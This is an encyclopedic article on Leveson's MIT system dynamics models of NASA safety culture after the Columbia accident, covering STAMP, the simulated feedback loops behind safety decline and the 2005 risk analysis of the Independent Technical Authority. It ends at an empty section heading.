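# Leveson's system dynamics model of NASA safety culture after the Columbia accident

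## The Columbia accident and the method used to study NASA's safety culture

Leveson's system dynamics model of NASA safety culture is a computer simulation of how the risk of a Space Shuttle accident builds up at NASA over many years. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics who works on system safety, led the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that built it after the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003. Safety culture here means the part of an organisation's shared values and habits that governs how it treats safety and risk. In 2005 the group used the model to analyse the Independent Technical Authority (ITA), a body NASA was then creating to keep safety decisions free of schedule and budget pressure. Some writers on AI safety have since drawn on the work to discuss safety culture at AI companies.

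### The accident and the board's findings

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven astronauts aboard died. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the heat protection on the left wing's leading edge. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure until the wing failed.

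The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put as much weight on NASA's organisation as on the foam. Debris had damaged the Shuttle on every flight, the board noted, and over 22 years managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. When engineers asked for images of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers refused, and the engineers then had to prove that a danger existed without pictures that might have shown it. In the board's view, a sound safety culture instead requires proof that an operation is safe.

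Schedule pressure came largely from the International Space Station, whose assembly depended on Shuttle flights. Money was also short. NASA had cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half, and it rejected or deferred nearly all of the safety upgrades it had presented to Congress in 2000. The safety organisation was too weak to resist these pressures. The Shuttle programme bought its safety services from NASA's field centres, so safety staff were funded by the people whose work they checked. At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and in one pre-launch review had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The programme manager, who was responsible for the safety of the whole Shuttle, had a safety staff of one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety personnel attended the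 meetings about the foam strike but were "largely silent".

### Why the board wanted an independent technical authority

Investigators had told NASA much of this before. After the Shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the Rogers Commission called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and left safety work dependent on other programmes for money. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, complained about the funding in 1990. In 1999, a NASA review team found that the safety organisation still lacked independence.

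The board chose to change who controlled the Shuttle's technology. It had also considered asking for better policies and procedures, which it thought too limited on their own, and grounding the Shuttle, which it did not want to do.

Its reasoning was that the Shuttle programme had a conflict of interest, because it held all authority over schedule and cost as well as safety, technical requirements and waivers. A waiver is formal permission to proceed without meeting a technical requirement. A manager responsible for meeting a launch date therefore also had a say in which requirements could be set aside to meet it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items on NASA's critical list whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than 36 percent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

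The recommended authority would write the Shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also run the hazard reporting systems, decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards across the whole vehicle and verify independently that each Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

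The board took the idea from organisations that already worked this way. The Navy's reactor programme, which separates technical authority from programme management, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation is a non-profit centre that independently checks Air Force launches. The expendable rockets it checked had a failure rate of 2.9 percent, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. These figures are suggestive at best, because military and commercial launches differ in many ways besides who approves them, and the board itself acknowledged that the organisations differed from NASA in size, complexity and mission. The conflict of interest is a stronger argument for the ITA than these comparisons.

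The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had "no confidence" that other corrective actions would make the Shuttle safer without changes to management. Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004) reported that in May 2004 NASA's chiefs of engineering and safety were still working out the details of the authority the board had asked for. By then the agency had a new NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which took on technical questions from staff and managers, but it was separate from that authority.

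### STAMP and the chain of events

The reforms that followed the 1986 Challenger accident had decayed until the same pressures returned, which raised the question of how long any new safety body would last. To study that kind of decay, Leveson's group needed a theory of accidents that could count an organisation's slow drift as a cause.

Most accident models describe a chain of events, in which each event had to happen for the next one to follow. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, gives the example of a car crash: an object appears in the road, the driver brakes, and the car skids into a tree. Leveson says such chains work well when a physical part has broken, but less well for other accidents. The investigator must decide which background conditions to include (the wet road, the driver's speed, the lack of anti-lock brakes), and the method gives little guidance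 on the choice. Feedback, where an effect acts back on its own cause, is also hard to include because a chain runs in only one direction. In some accidents, no part breaks. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these "system accidents" because they arise from the way working parts interact.

Leveson had first tried to repair the chain model. In 1995 she proposed adding two layers above the events, one for the conditions that allowed them and one for systemic factors, meaning the organisational or technical causes behind visible symptoms. She then applied the scheme to eight aerospace accidents. The layers made omissions and bias easier to spot but helped little in deciding which conditions and systemic factors to include, so she concluded that she needed a different sort of model.

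That model is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), which explains accidents as failures to control behaviour within safe limits. Control here includes policies, procedures and shared values as well as direct orders. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) compare control to a thermostat, which measures and adjusts. STAMP's three basic concepts are constraints, levels of control and process models. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) illustrate all three in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*.

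A constraint is a limit that a system must stay within to be safe. For example, when a spacecraft lands on another planet, its descent engines must stay on until it reaches the surface. NASA's Mars Polar Lander violated this constraint because its software treated sensor noise as a sign of touchdown and shut the engines down too early. Every component had worked as specified, which makes this a system accident in Perrow's sense.

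A safety control structure consists of levels of control, from the legislature through regulators and company managers down to the machinery. The levels impose constraints on one another, with instructions passing down and feedback passing up. The MIT group's example is Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had eliminated a government water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries. The ministries therefore lost the feedback they needed to oversee the water supply. Each decision that led to this had seemed safe when officials made it.

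A process model is a human or automatic controller's understanding of the system it controls. It includes the system's current state, how its variables should relate to each other, and how its state can change. Accidents often follow when the model no longer matches the system. In an example from Columbia, a mission manager believes that foam shedding is only a maintenance issue and so has little reason to ask for photographs of the wing.

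Leveson's group goes further and holds that if the event that triggers an accident had not happened, another triggering event would have occurred. This is hard to test, since nobody can rerun the Shuttle programme without the foam strike. There is some evidence that STAMP helps analysts find hazards. Leveson used it on TCAS II, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and compared the result with a high-quality fault tree, a branching form of event chain, that another organisation had made for the same system. She judged the STAMP analysis more complete, but she was assessing her own method, and aviation equipment and its human operators are easier to analyse than the culture of a government agency.

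### How system dynamics works

A diagram of a safety control structure shows the structure at one point in time. It can show that a laboratory has closed, but not what pressures led to the closure or how quickly oversight weakened afterward. To study change over time, the MIT group used system dynamics, a simulation method that the computer pioneer Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s.

The method describes a system in terms of stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of safety engineers at NASA. Flows, such as hiring and retirement, raise or lower it. Stocks and flows affect one another in feedback loops. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, whether it is a rise or a fall. A balancing loop counteracts change by adjusting a quantity in proportion to the gap between its present and desired values, so that the gap shrinks.

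Delays complicate both. A ship responds slowly to its rudder, so an impatient helmsman keeps turning the wheel and overshoots. The problem is worse for safety, because an organisation that cuts its safety work may go years without an accident, which makes the cuts look harmless.

Leveson and colleagues explain the mechanics with news spreading among 100 people. There are two stocks, the people who know the news (1 at the start) and the people who do not (99). One flow carries people from the second stock to the first, at a rate that depends on contacts between the two groups:

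rate of sharing = (people who know × people who do not know) / 100

One way to read the formula is that each person who has not heard the news meets one other person a month, and the chance that the other person has heard it equals the share of the population who have.

| People who know | People who do not | New people told per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
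| 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.99 |

The news spreads slowly at first, fastest when half the people know it, and then slowly again. A reinforcing loop drives the early growth, since the more people know, the more there are to tell others. A balancing loop later slows the spread, because fewer people are left to tell. The shift from speeding up to slowing down at the midpoint comes entirely from the structure of the two loops, without any change in people's behaviour.

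A computer simulates this by calculating the rate at which people hear the news, moving the corresponding number into the group who know over a small time step, and repeating. This example can also be solved exactly: after *t* months, the number who know is 100 / (1 + 99e^(−t)), which reaches 50 after about 4.6 months and 99 after about 9.2. The Shuttle model has far more variables, and the group ran it by numerical simulation. It also includes quantities that are much harder to measure, such as morale and the status of the safety organisation. The modellers had to choose a scale for each of these and decide how strongly it affects the other variables.

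### The hypothesis and the three studies

The project set out to test the hypothesis that safety culture can be "modeled, analyzed and engineered just like physical systems". If so, an agency could simulate a reorganisation before carrying it out, much as engineers simulate a wing before building it. The group expected each NASA centre, project and discipline to have its own culture. It warned that new structures and procedures would lower risk only temporarily if the underlying values stayed the same.

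Leveson had served on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, and on other NASA advisory committees. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board lists her among its outside experts. Shortly after the accident, she and colleagues from MIT's engineering and management schools formed a working group. They entered a two-phase competition for a research grant from the Universities Space Research Association (USRA), a consortium with a NASA-funded centre for research on project management.

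The first phase lasted from September 2004 to February 2005 and produced the first Shuttle model. Leveson was principal investigator. Her co-investigators were Betty Barrett, John Carroll, Joel Cutcher-Gershenfeld, Nicolas Dulac and David Zipkin, a mix of engineers and specialists in organisations. The team had also meant to map NASA's safety control structure, but decided that it was "too much of a mess" to support a useful analysis, and put most of their effort into system dynamics. Their sources were Leveson's own experience, conversations with current and former NASA employees, accident reports, books and the better press coverage. At the end of the phase, Leveson and colleagues said they had shown that such models were feasible, which is a much weaker claim than that the models are right.

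One of the group's early simulations tested an independent technical authority (ITA). After seeing the simulation, NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer asked for a full risk analysis of the ITA as the agency planned to introduce it. The group, which Stephen Friedenthal had now joined, delivered its report in June 2005. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge in their conference paper of that year that the ITA programme, the subject of the analysis, partly funded the work.

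In the spring of 2006 NASA's Exploration Systems Mission Directorate, which was developing the spacecraft meant to follow the Shuttle, asked for a model of its own. Dulac, Owens and colleagues published the resulting report, *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation*, in March 2007. Leveson was again principal investigator, and the funders included the directorate, USRA and the National Science Foundation. This time the group interviewed 44 NASA employees, a much firmer basis than the informal conversations used for the Shuttle model. In the report they also caution that the earlier ITA analysis used NASA's plan of March 2005, and that the agency was changing so fast that the models already needed updating.

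## Simulating how schedule and budget pressure weaken safety

Soon after the Columbia accident, Leveson's group drew a one-page diagram to explain how NASA's attention to safety had gradually declined. They turned it into a small simulation before building the full Shuttle model.

### Three feedback loops behind the Columbia accident

The diagram has three main variables: safety, complacency, and success in meeting the expected launch rate. Leveson and colleagues link them through three feedback loops.

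In the reinforcing loop "Pushing the Limit" (R1), outside pressure makes managers push for more launches. When the programme delivers them, its success raises expectations, which bring more pressure. On its own, this loop would drive the launch rate up without end.

"Limits to Success" (B1) is a larger balancing loop around the first. Launch pressure and budget cuts lower the priority of safety programmes. Safety work shrinks and the Shuttle becomes less safe, until an accident ends the run of success, which is the only way this loop restrains the launch rate.

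"Problems have been fixed" (B2) is also a balancing loop, and it works against safety. When engineers fix problems, the programme runs longer without trouble. People conclude the danger has passed and cut back the work that had made the Shuttle safer.

The group later added that safety work itself delays launches, which gives managers under schedule pressure another reason to cut it. In *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, Dulac, Owens and colleagues redrew the diagram with five loops, including one for tight budgets called "Do More with Less". They found the simple version useful for explaining the accident to NASA managers and astronauts.

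### Why cuts look harmless for years

The diagram leaves out delays, although the argument depends on them. Managers take the years without an accident after a cut as proof that it did no harm, so they cut further.

*Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, describes the same pattern across industries. A high accident rate leads to close oversight, which lowers the rate. Once accidents are rare, inspections and training start to look expensive and excessive, and budget pressure leads to cuts. The accident rate stays low for a while after oversight weakens, so when accidents return, few people connect them with the earlier cuts. NASA set up one of the best safety programmes of its time after the Apollo fire of 1967. Within two decades, the agency had declared the Shuttle "operational" and reduced its safety organisations because it believed routine flights needed less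 checking.

*A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, traces the conflict between safety and performance to their different time horizons. Managers can measure performance within months but observe safety only indirectly and over many years. A manager who looked far enough ahead would see less of a conflict, because an accident also destroys performance.

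When the group ran the small model, risk went up and down in cycles. A pair of equations, far simpler than the group's own model, shows how this can happen. Let *R* be risk and *E* be safety effort, each measured as a distance from its steady level. Extra effort lowers risk gradually, and high risk leads managers to build up effort gradually:

dR/dt = −aE  and  dE/dt = bR

Combining the two equations gives d²R/dt² = −abR, which describes a steady oscillation with period 2π/√(ab) that continues without any outside shock. Effort falls fastest when risk is lowest, because safety then looks like a solved problem. Managers are still cutting effort when risk starts to climb again.

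Dulac and colleagues also concluded in their 2005 paper that safety needs the most careful examination when the programme seems highly successful. They called this the model's main counter-intuitive finding. NASA's fatal accidents of 1967, 1986 and 2003 look like a cycle, but three dates are very weak evidence for one, and the group knew all three when it drew the diagram. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent but can't establish that it is correct.

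One remedy is to have an outside body enforce fixed safety standards, so that schedule and budget pressure can no longer drive the loops by reducing safety effort. Marais and Leveson add that internal safety goals tend to slip, sometimes through repeatedly postponed deadlines, and that external standards make this easier to see.

### The full Shuttle model

The group could learn little about particular policies from the small model because it was too simple, so they built a larger one. They drew on interviews, Leveson's own experience, and investigations of both Shuttle accidents and of robotic missions that failed or ran into trouble, such as Mars Climate Orbiter. Accident reports can suggest causes, but they give little idea of how often schedule pressure and complacency occur in programmes that never have an accident, where both may be just as common.

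The model has nine submodels. The group kept each one small enough for a NASA manager to understand, because it believed decision-makers would not trust a model they couldn't follow.

| Submodel | What it calculates | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| Launch rate | How often the Shuttle flies | Management expectations, backlog of flights, safety delays |
| Perceived success | How well senior managers think the programme is doing | Successful launches, accidents |
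| Safety resource allocation | Safety's share of the budget | Priority of safety against launches, schedule pressure, recent accident history |
| Safety status | Prestige and influence of the safety organisation | Management priority, funding, rewards, rank of its leaders |
| Safety knowledge, skills and staffing | Number and experience of safety staff | Hiring, retirement, funding, share of work given to contractors |
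| Safety efforts and efficacy | How well staff find and reduce hazards | Staff skills, money, standards, lessons from past incidents |
| Incident learning and corrective action | How many problems staff report, investigate and fix | Technical risk, fear of reporting, workload, schedule pressure |
| Shuttle ageing and maintenance | The effective age of the vehicles | Launch rate, maintenance, upgrades |
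| Technical risk | How vulnerable the Shuttle is to an accident | Vehicle age, inspections, safety efforts, type of repair |

The model expresses technical risk as a relative index rather than a probability. Launch rate is central to it. A high launch rate without accidents raises perceived success, which leads senior managers to treat the Shuttle as inherently safe and give safety less priority and less money. Frequent launches also wear out the vehicles and leave engineers less time to investigate problems.

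A cut to the safety budget shows how the parts of the model affect one another. NASA hires fewer safety engineers, and the remaining staff have less experience and find it harder to oversee contractors. They investigate fewer incidents and tend to fix only the symptoms of problems. Maintenance also suffers, so the vehicles age faster. The cut also lowers the safety organisation's standing, which makes good engineers less willing to join it and other employees less willing to take part in safety work. Employees who see no response to their reports stop making them, and with fewer reports, engineers come to think the Shuttle is safer than it is.

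As technical risk rises in the model, senior managers judge it mainly by counting launches and accidents, while engineers respond to reported problems. A weaker safety organisation finds fewer reasons to delay a launch and has less authority to insist on a delay, so the Shuttle may fly more often at first. Each successful flight raises perceived success and lowers the priority of safety, which makes the next budget cut easier.

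The modellers had to decide how strong each of these effects is. For many of them, they used a table, in effect a curve they drew themselves, to set, for example, how success affects management's safety priority. The model's diagrams contain more than 30 such tables. They also include a setting for the level of risk at which a simulated accident occurs, so the dates of these accidents depend partly on a number the modellers chose.

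### What happens after a simulated accident

Leveson and colleagues first ran the model with its standard settings for 1,000 months. Immediately after each accident, concern for safety rises above concern for performance, but it soon falls back. Attention to systemic factors also rises temporarily, lasting roughly as long as the Shuttle stays grounded. Once flights resume, performance becomes the greater concern again.

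In the model, technical risk dips only slightly after an accident, then keeps rising because of ageing vehicles, deferred maintenance, superficial repairs and thin safety budgets. The return of old pressures between Challenger and Columbia is consistent with this pattern, but the group used those two accidents to build the model, so they are not an independent test of it.

Another weakness is that each simulation runs for a thousand months, or about 83 years, while the Shuttle flew for only 30. Most of each run therefore describes a fleet far older than any NASA operated, under managers whose habits never change. The early part of a run is more trustworthy than the later part, because small errors in the assumed effects accumulate over decades.

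### Fixing symptoms and hiring contractors

Besides an early test of the ITA, the group ran two scenarios to see how policy changes would affect risk.

One simulation compared different responses to an accident. If NASA fixes only symptoms, such as the foam or the faulty O-ring seal that destroyed Challenger, risk rises quickly. Risk stays much lower if NASA fixes only systemic factors. If NASA tries to fix both, risk falls between the two, because the model's budget is fixed and each kind of repair is only partly done.

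Much of this result comes from the technical risk submodel's assumption that repairing symptoms has an insignificant effect on risk, while repairing root causes has a large and lasting one. The scenario shows how this difference accumulates, but it provides no evidence that the difference exists. Taken literally, the scenario also implies that NASA should have left the foam alone and spent the money elsewhere, which nobody would recommend because foam had just destroyed an orbiter.

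A weaker claim, that organisations spend too little on root causes, has some outside support. Marais and Leveson cite research by John Carroll, a member of the MIT group, and colleagues on problem investigations at nuclear plants. Investigators tended to settle on a few immediate causes whose remedies were obvious, easy to carry out and acceptable to powerful people. The plants had put considerable resources into these investigations, so more money alone would not have solved the problem.

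The other scenario varied how much work NASA gives to contractors. Increasing contracting from a low level has little effect on risk until NASA no longer has enough experienced staff to oversee the contractors and integrate their work. Past this tipping point, reinforcing loops overwhelm the balancing loops that had kept the system stable, and risk escalates.

This result is more useful than the one about symptoms because it gives a reason to doubt the plausible assumption that contracting can safely keep growing if it has done no harm so far. However, the published graphs show risk without a numerical scale, and the group does not say how much of its work NASA could safely contract out. The group later argued that knowing a tipping point exists can matter more than knowing its exact value, but the value matters a great deal to a manager deciding whether to contract out another 100 jobs.

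### How the group checked the model

The group checked each submodel before connecting it to the others. Experts on NASA and on safety culture reviewed it, and the modellers ran it to see whether the results looked reasonable. Dulac and colleagues also describe removing important feedback loops and comparing the model's behaviour with what they had expected. For instance, the resource submodel should produce constant safety funding when there is no outside pressure on the budget.

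These checks catch mistakes in logic, but they can't show that the model has the right causes in the right proportions, since several different models could look reasonable to an expert. The experts had probably also read the same accident reports as the modellers, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. A stronger test would compare simulated staffing, incident reports or waivers with NASA's actual records over the same years.

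Leveson and colleagues reply to part of this concern by saying that they are doing risk analysis, not risk assessment. They are trying to understand which technical and organisational factors contribute to risk, how much each contributes, and how this changes over time, whereas risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of an accident.

That is a fair answer to the objection that the simulated accidents happen on invented dates, but it doesn't settle whether the model ranks policies correctly. The answer to "how much each contributes" depends on the same curves that the modellers drew, so the direction of an effect is more reliable than its size. A ranking is most convincing when it stays the same under large changes to the assumptions.

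### The 2007 model of spacecraft development

Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007) interviewed 44 people in 41 sessions at NASA headquarters and three NASA centres for their model of the agency's exploration directorate, described in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*. In 38 of the sessions, the interviewees examined part of the model, and their comments led to changes in its structure and equations. The researchers also used public data on NASA's budgets and workforce. Where experts disagreed, they varied the disputed values to see whether the disagreement mattered. Someone who had not helped build the model took part in testing it.

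The directorate was not yet flying anything, so this model follows design work. Managers apply pressure in proportion to how far the project has fallen behind:

schedule pressure = K × (planned fraction of work completed − actual fraction completed)

A high value of *K* represents a manager who reacts strongly to small delays. A similar equation models the pressure to finish safety analyses in time for designers to use them.

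Dulac and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a project of 1,000 tasks over 100 months that loses 20 percent of its workforce capacity in month 30. Without schedule pressure, the project falls steadily further behind. With pressure, staff work faster and recover some of the lost time, but they also become exhausted, which slows them down and leads to subtle mistakes that need correcting later. Managers also push safety and integration work aside to get hardware built, so problems that early analysis would have caught turn up after the design is complete. Adding this last effect to the model raises the share of tasks needing rework about tenfold.

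The group then varied *K* from 0 to 10 for both kinds of pressure. Aggressive schedule enforcement changed the completion time by less than two percent, or under two months on a planned eight-year development, but greatly reduced safety. Giving safety analysis a higher priority greatly improved safety and lowered cost, because designers had less to redo.

In the simulation, costs also fell when schedule pressure was high and safety priority was low, because the project finished a little earlier, but the resulting spacecraft was less safe. A manager who watched only the budget could choose this option and believe it was working.

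The safety result is weaker than it first appears because of how the model measures safety. Its index combines the share of hazard analyses that designers use, the quality of those analyses, and the share of designs that fully meet safety requirements. A policy of doing more and better hazard analysis on time will raise the index almost by definition, but the model cannot be used to test whether that policy prevents accidents. Dulac and colleagues warn that doubling the index does not mean halving the number of accidents.

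The cost result is less circular because it depends on rework. The modellers adapted the basic rework loop from work on a dispute between the US Navy and the shipbuilder Ingalls, which had sued to recover cost overruns that it blamed on the Navy's design changes. The Navy was sceptical until it saw a system dynamics model of the effects and had the chance to incorporate its criticisms, and the parties settled in 1978. The group says that earlier studies of project management had paid little attention to the link between neglected safety work and extra rework, so the claim that safety saves money depends on the part of the loop with the least outside evidence.

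Other scenarios tested what NASA could do about these pressures. Giving safety staff more influence and authority greatly improved safety but slightly increased cost and schedule length, because managers could no longer avoid delays by accepting unresolved design problems. Appointing respected technical leaders to safety jobs had a similar benefit at minimal cost. Reserves of time and money also helped, because they gave managers less reason to pressure staff. Small yearly changes to requirements were almost as damaging as much larger changes every five years.

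The modellers assumed that a civil servant costs less than a contractor, because the contractor's employer adds a profit margin. Some NASA staff who saw the results disagreed, pointing to the overhead costs of employing civil servants. Under the modellers' assumption, the same budget pays for fewer people when more of them are contractors, which is part of why the model finds that greater dependence on contractors makes the final spacecraft less safe. The group replied that NASA could easily change the assumption, and it published the model so that others could do so.

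Dulac and colleagues go too far in concluding that this study and the earlier ITA analysis validated their hypothesis that safety culture can be modelled and engineered like a physical system. Engineers trust a model of a wing because they have compared its predictions with measurements of real wings. The tests of this model did not compare a forecast with what later happened at NASA. The interviews do show that NASA staff could examine the model and help correct it, which is an advance on the Shuttle study.

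## The 2005 risk analysis of the Independent Technical Authority

Before NASA commissioned a full analysis of the ITA, Leveson and colleagues tried out a rough version of it in their Shuttle model. Adding the ITA lowered risk but did not stop it from rising, because the vehicles still aged and people still grew complacent. The improvement came from four assumptions:

- NASA would appoint senior, highly regarded people to make safety decisions.
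- Those people would have more power and authority than their predecessors.
- Employees could report problems without fear, so NASA would hear about more problems and investigate more of them.
- Reviewers would judge proposed repairs without bias and favour those that dealt with systemic factors.

Together these describe an ITA that already works, so the simulation gives some idea of how much a good ITA could help, but it doesn't show whether NASA would succeed in creating one.

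For the full study, NASA also wanted ways to measure whether the real ITA was effective. The group replaced the submodel for the status of the safety organisation with an ITA submodel, and combined the simulation with a hazard analysis of NASA's plan. The 2005 conference paper and the 2007 report on spacecraft development later summarised the method and main results.

### From one hazard to 250 risks

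NASA designed the ITA as a network of individuals with no department of its own. The Chief Engineer held the authority and delegated it to senior engineers called technical warrant holders. Each controlled the technical requirements for one system, such as the Orbiter, or for one engineering discipline across the agency. Engineers who worked on projects also served as trusted agents, supplying the information and analysis that warrant holders relied on. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same standing as a programme manager, and either could take a disagreement to headquarters.

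The study had seven steps. In the first, the group defined the hazard the ITA was meant to control: "poor engineering and management decision-making leading to an accident". Dulac and colleagues list four requirements for preventing it:

1. Safety comes first in technical decisions.
2. Highly qualified experts make the safety-related technical decisions, with broad participation from the workforce.
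3. Engineers and managers have safety analyses from the earliest design work onward and use them throughout the system's life.
4. Employees can fully express technical concerns, and NASA has a process for resolving the conflicts that follow.

Hardly anyone at NASA would have objected to these general requirements, so the group divided each into more specific ones. Under the first, safety-related technical decisions must be independent of cost and schedule. Under the second, a programme may not carry out such a decision until the responsible technical decision-maker has approved it. The fourth includes an appeals channel for complaints about the safety structure itself.

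In the second step, the group modelled the safety control structure with the ITA added. They recorded the duties of each part of the organisation, the feedback that part needed and the ways its control could fail. A system warrant holder, for instance, had to approve the system's technical requirements, any changes to them, and the plans for verifying that the system met them.

In the third step, the group traced every requirement to the people responsible for it. This showed that NASA's plan had left out some duties and assigned others to more than one person. Overlapping duties can be as dangerous as missing ones. In the Walkerton water contamination, for example, two government ministries each thought the other had followed up on earlier reports of poor water quality.

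The fourth step was a detailed hazard analysis. The group identified four general ways in which the ITA could fail:

- It approves unsafe decisions.
- It blocks safe decisions.
- It takes too long to decide.
- It makes good decisions that have too little effect on how NASA designs, builds and operates its spacecraft.

The list includes an overcautious or slow ITA because it would obstruct NASA's work and lose the support it needed to survive. The analysts applied the four failures to each duty in the control structure. For example, they identified four risks in the Chief Engineer's duty to develop, monitor and maintain technical standards: nobody writes the standards, the standards are inadequate, outside pressure weakens them over time through a flawed approval process, or they stay the same while conditions change. The last two risks develop over time, so checking the standards only when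 the ITA opened would miss them.

The group repeated this across the organisation and identified 250 risks, most of which it thought important and hard to dismiss. That was far too many for NASA to assess one by one, so in the fifth step the group sorted them into immediate and substantial concerns, longer-term concerns, and those that NASA could handle through its standard processes.

The sixth step, simulation, helped rank the risks. According to Dulac and colleagues, about three-quarters of the 250 risks corresponded to variables in the model. They rated each of these risks low, medium or high according to how much its variable changed when they altered the ITA's settings. This is a reasonable way to find the risks that depend most on how well the ITA works, but a poor measure of importance, because a dangerous variable may hardly change. The effective age of the Shuttle got a low rating,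 for example, although ageing is one of the main reasons risk rises in the model. The method also left the other quarter of the risks unrated.

### 200 simulated versions of the ITA

The group used a Monte Carlo analysis to see how the ITA might develop. They ran the model 200 times, each time randomly varying the ITA's settings by up to 30 percent above or below their standard values, and tracked technical risk and a combined score for the ITA's effectiveness and credibility.

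The runs fell into two groups. In more than 75 percent of them, the ITA quickly reached its maximum effectiveness and kept risk very low for decades. Even in these runs, the ITA's effectiveness slowly declined as complacency set in and the quality of safety analyses fell, then levelled off.

In the other runs, the ITA also began well but soon collapsed, for example because it had too few resources or no power over operational decisions. Once its effectiveness fell past a tipping point, reinforcing loops drove risk upward and serious accidents became frequent. NASA then put more money into safety analysis, but the ITA had already lost too much credibility to use it. Its overloaded staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the Shuttle flying.

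The 75 percent success rate in the first result depends on the standard values the modellers chose and on how far they varied them, so it should not be read as the real ITA's chance of success. In an invented example, success depends only on funding, and the ITA needs at least 85 units. If the standard value is 100 and every value within 30 percent of it is equally likely, funding ranges from 70 to 130 and the ITA succeeds in 75 percent of runs. Changing only the standard value, to 90, shifts the range to 63 to 117 and lowers the success rate to 59 percent. The group also varied only the ITA's settings, so the 200 runs leave out any uncertainty about the rest of the Shuttle model.

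The split between the two outcomes is more informative than the percentage. If the model's structure is roughly right, a slightly underfunded ITA may do much worse than a fully funded one, and extra money after an accident may come too late. Judging the ITA in its early months would also be unreliable, because it looks promising then in both outcomes.

The two summaries give different explanations for a serious accident or incident that occurs in the successful runs around month 850, about 71 years into the simulation. In their 2005 paper, Dulac and colleagues attribute it to ageing vehicles and infrastructure, which cause problems that even a strong ITA has difficulty eliminating. In the 2007 report, Dulac and colleagues write that they "injected" an incident or accident near the end of the simulations. If they inserted it by hand, its timing is not evidence that ageing eventually leads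 to an accident even under a good ITA, but it does test how the agency responds. Concern about safety jumps, and NASA turns to the ITA for solutions.

In these runs, the Shuttle ends up effectively older when the ITA succeeds, because a safer programme launches more often and wears its vehicles out faster.

### The investigation bottleneck

One loop that can drive the collapse involves the investigation of safety problems. When reports increase, warrant holders and trusted agents at first investigate faster, which forms a balancing loop that keeps the number of open cases under control. But trusted agents also have project work, and they can speed up only so much. Past that limit they cut corners, their corrective actions become less effective, and cases pile up. The extra workload reduces their capacity further, so the balancing loop becomes a reinforcing one.

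An invented example shows how this creates a tipping point. Suppose the staff can close 20 cases a month when nothing is waiting, and every 10 cases in the backlog reduce that number by one:

next month's backlog = backlog + new cases − (20 − backlog / 10)

With 18 new cases a month, the staff have no backlog. If a bad period brings 24 a month, the backlog reaches about 19 cases after four months, 24 after five and 86 after a year, by which time the staff can close only about 11 a month.

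The backlog slowly shrinks if new cases return to 18 a month after four months. If they take five months to return to that level, the backlog keeps growing, because by then the staff can no longer close 18 cases a month, which they once did easily.

Dulac and colleagues concluded that NASA should consider spreading technical decisions among more people. That would raise the limit but make consistent standards harder to maintain. If NASA spread the authority widely enough, projects would again be judging themselves.

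### Which measurements give early warning

The group also used the model to look for leading indicators, measurements that would warn NASA before risk had risen much. In the simulation, waivers were a lagging indicator because they accumulated in large numbers only once risk was already climbing fast. They had been an obvious candidate because thousands of them had built up before the Columbia accident.

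Waiver counts have another weakness, which the simulation did not cover. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, reported that after repeated criticism for having too many waivers, the Shuttle programme became reluctant to add more and found other ways around its requirements. Managers of the external tank project, for example, planned to avoid waivers by recording gaps in the tank's certification in a "Verification Limitations Document". When managers know that outsiders are counting waivers, the count may fall only because they are recording the same problems elsewhere.

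In the simulation, the number of problems under ITA investigation rose at the same time as risk. Dulac and colleagues call this number a promising leading indicator, but it gives managers no early warning because it doesn't rise before risk does. It is still useful because managers can count open cases but cannot observe risk directly. The count can mislead if warrant holders never hear about problems, so the group suggested checking it against NASA's separate database of problem reports.

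The group thought the ITA's effectiveness and credibility might give the earliest warning, because both were closely tied to the point at which risk began to rise rapidly. Nobody can measure credibility directly, so the group proposed watching whether the ITA could keep recruiting the "best of the best", since employees know which jobs carry prestige. If good engineers stop applying to become warrant holders, or leave soon after they start, the ITA is probably losing influence.

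This is the most original of the three suggestions and would be easy to try, since NASA already keeps records of applications and turnover. But there is little evidence for it. The modellers assumed that the ITA's prestige affects its ability to attract good people, and they did not check this against NASA's personnel records. Good engineers also change jobs for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a new spacecraft programme. Dulac and colleagues acknowledged that all these indicators needed more work on the real system, and that no single one was likely to be enough.

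### Trusted agents and the recommendations

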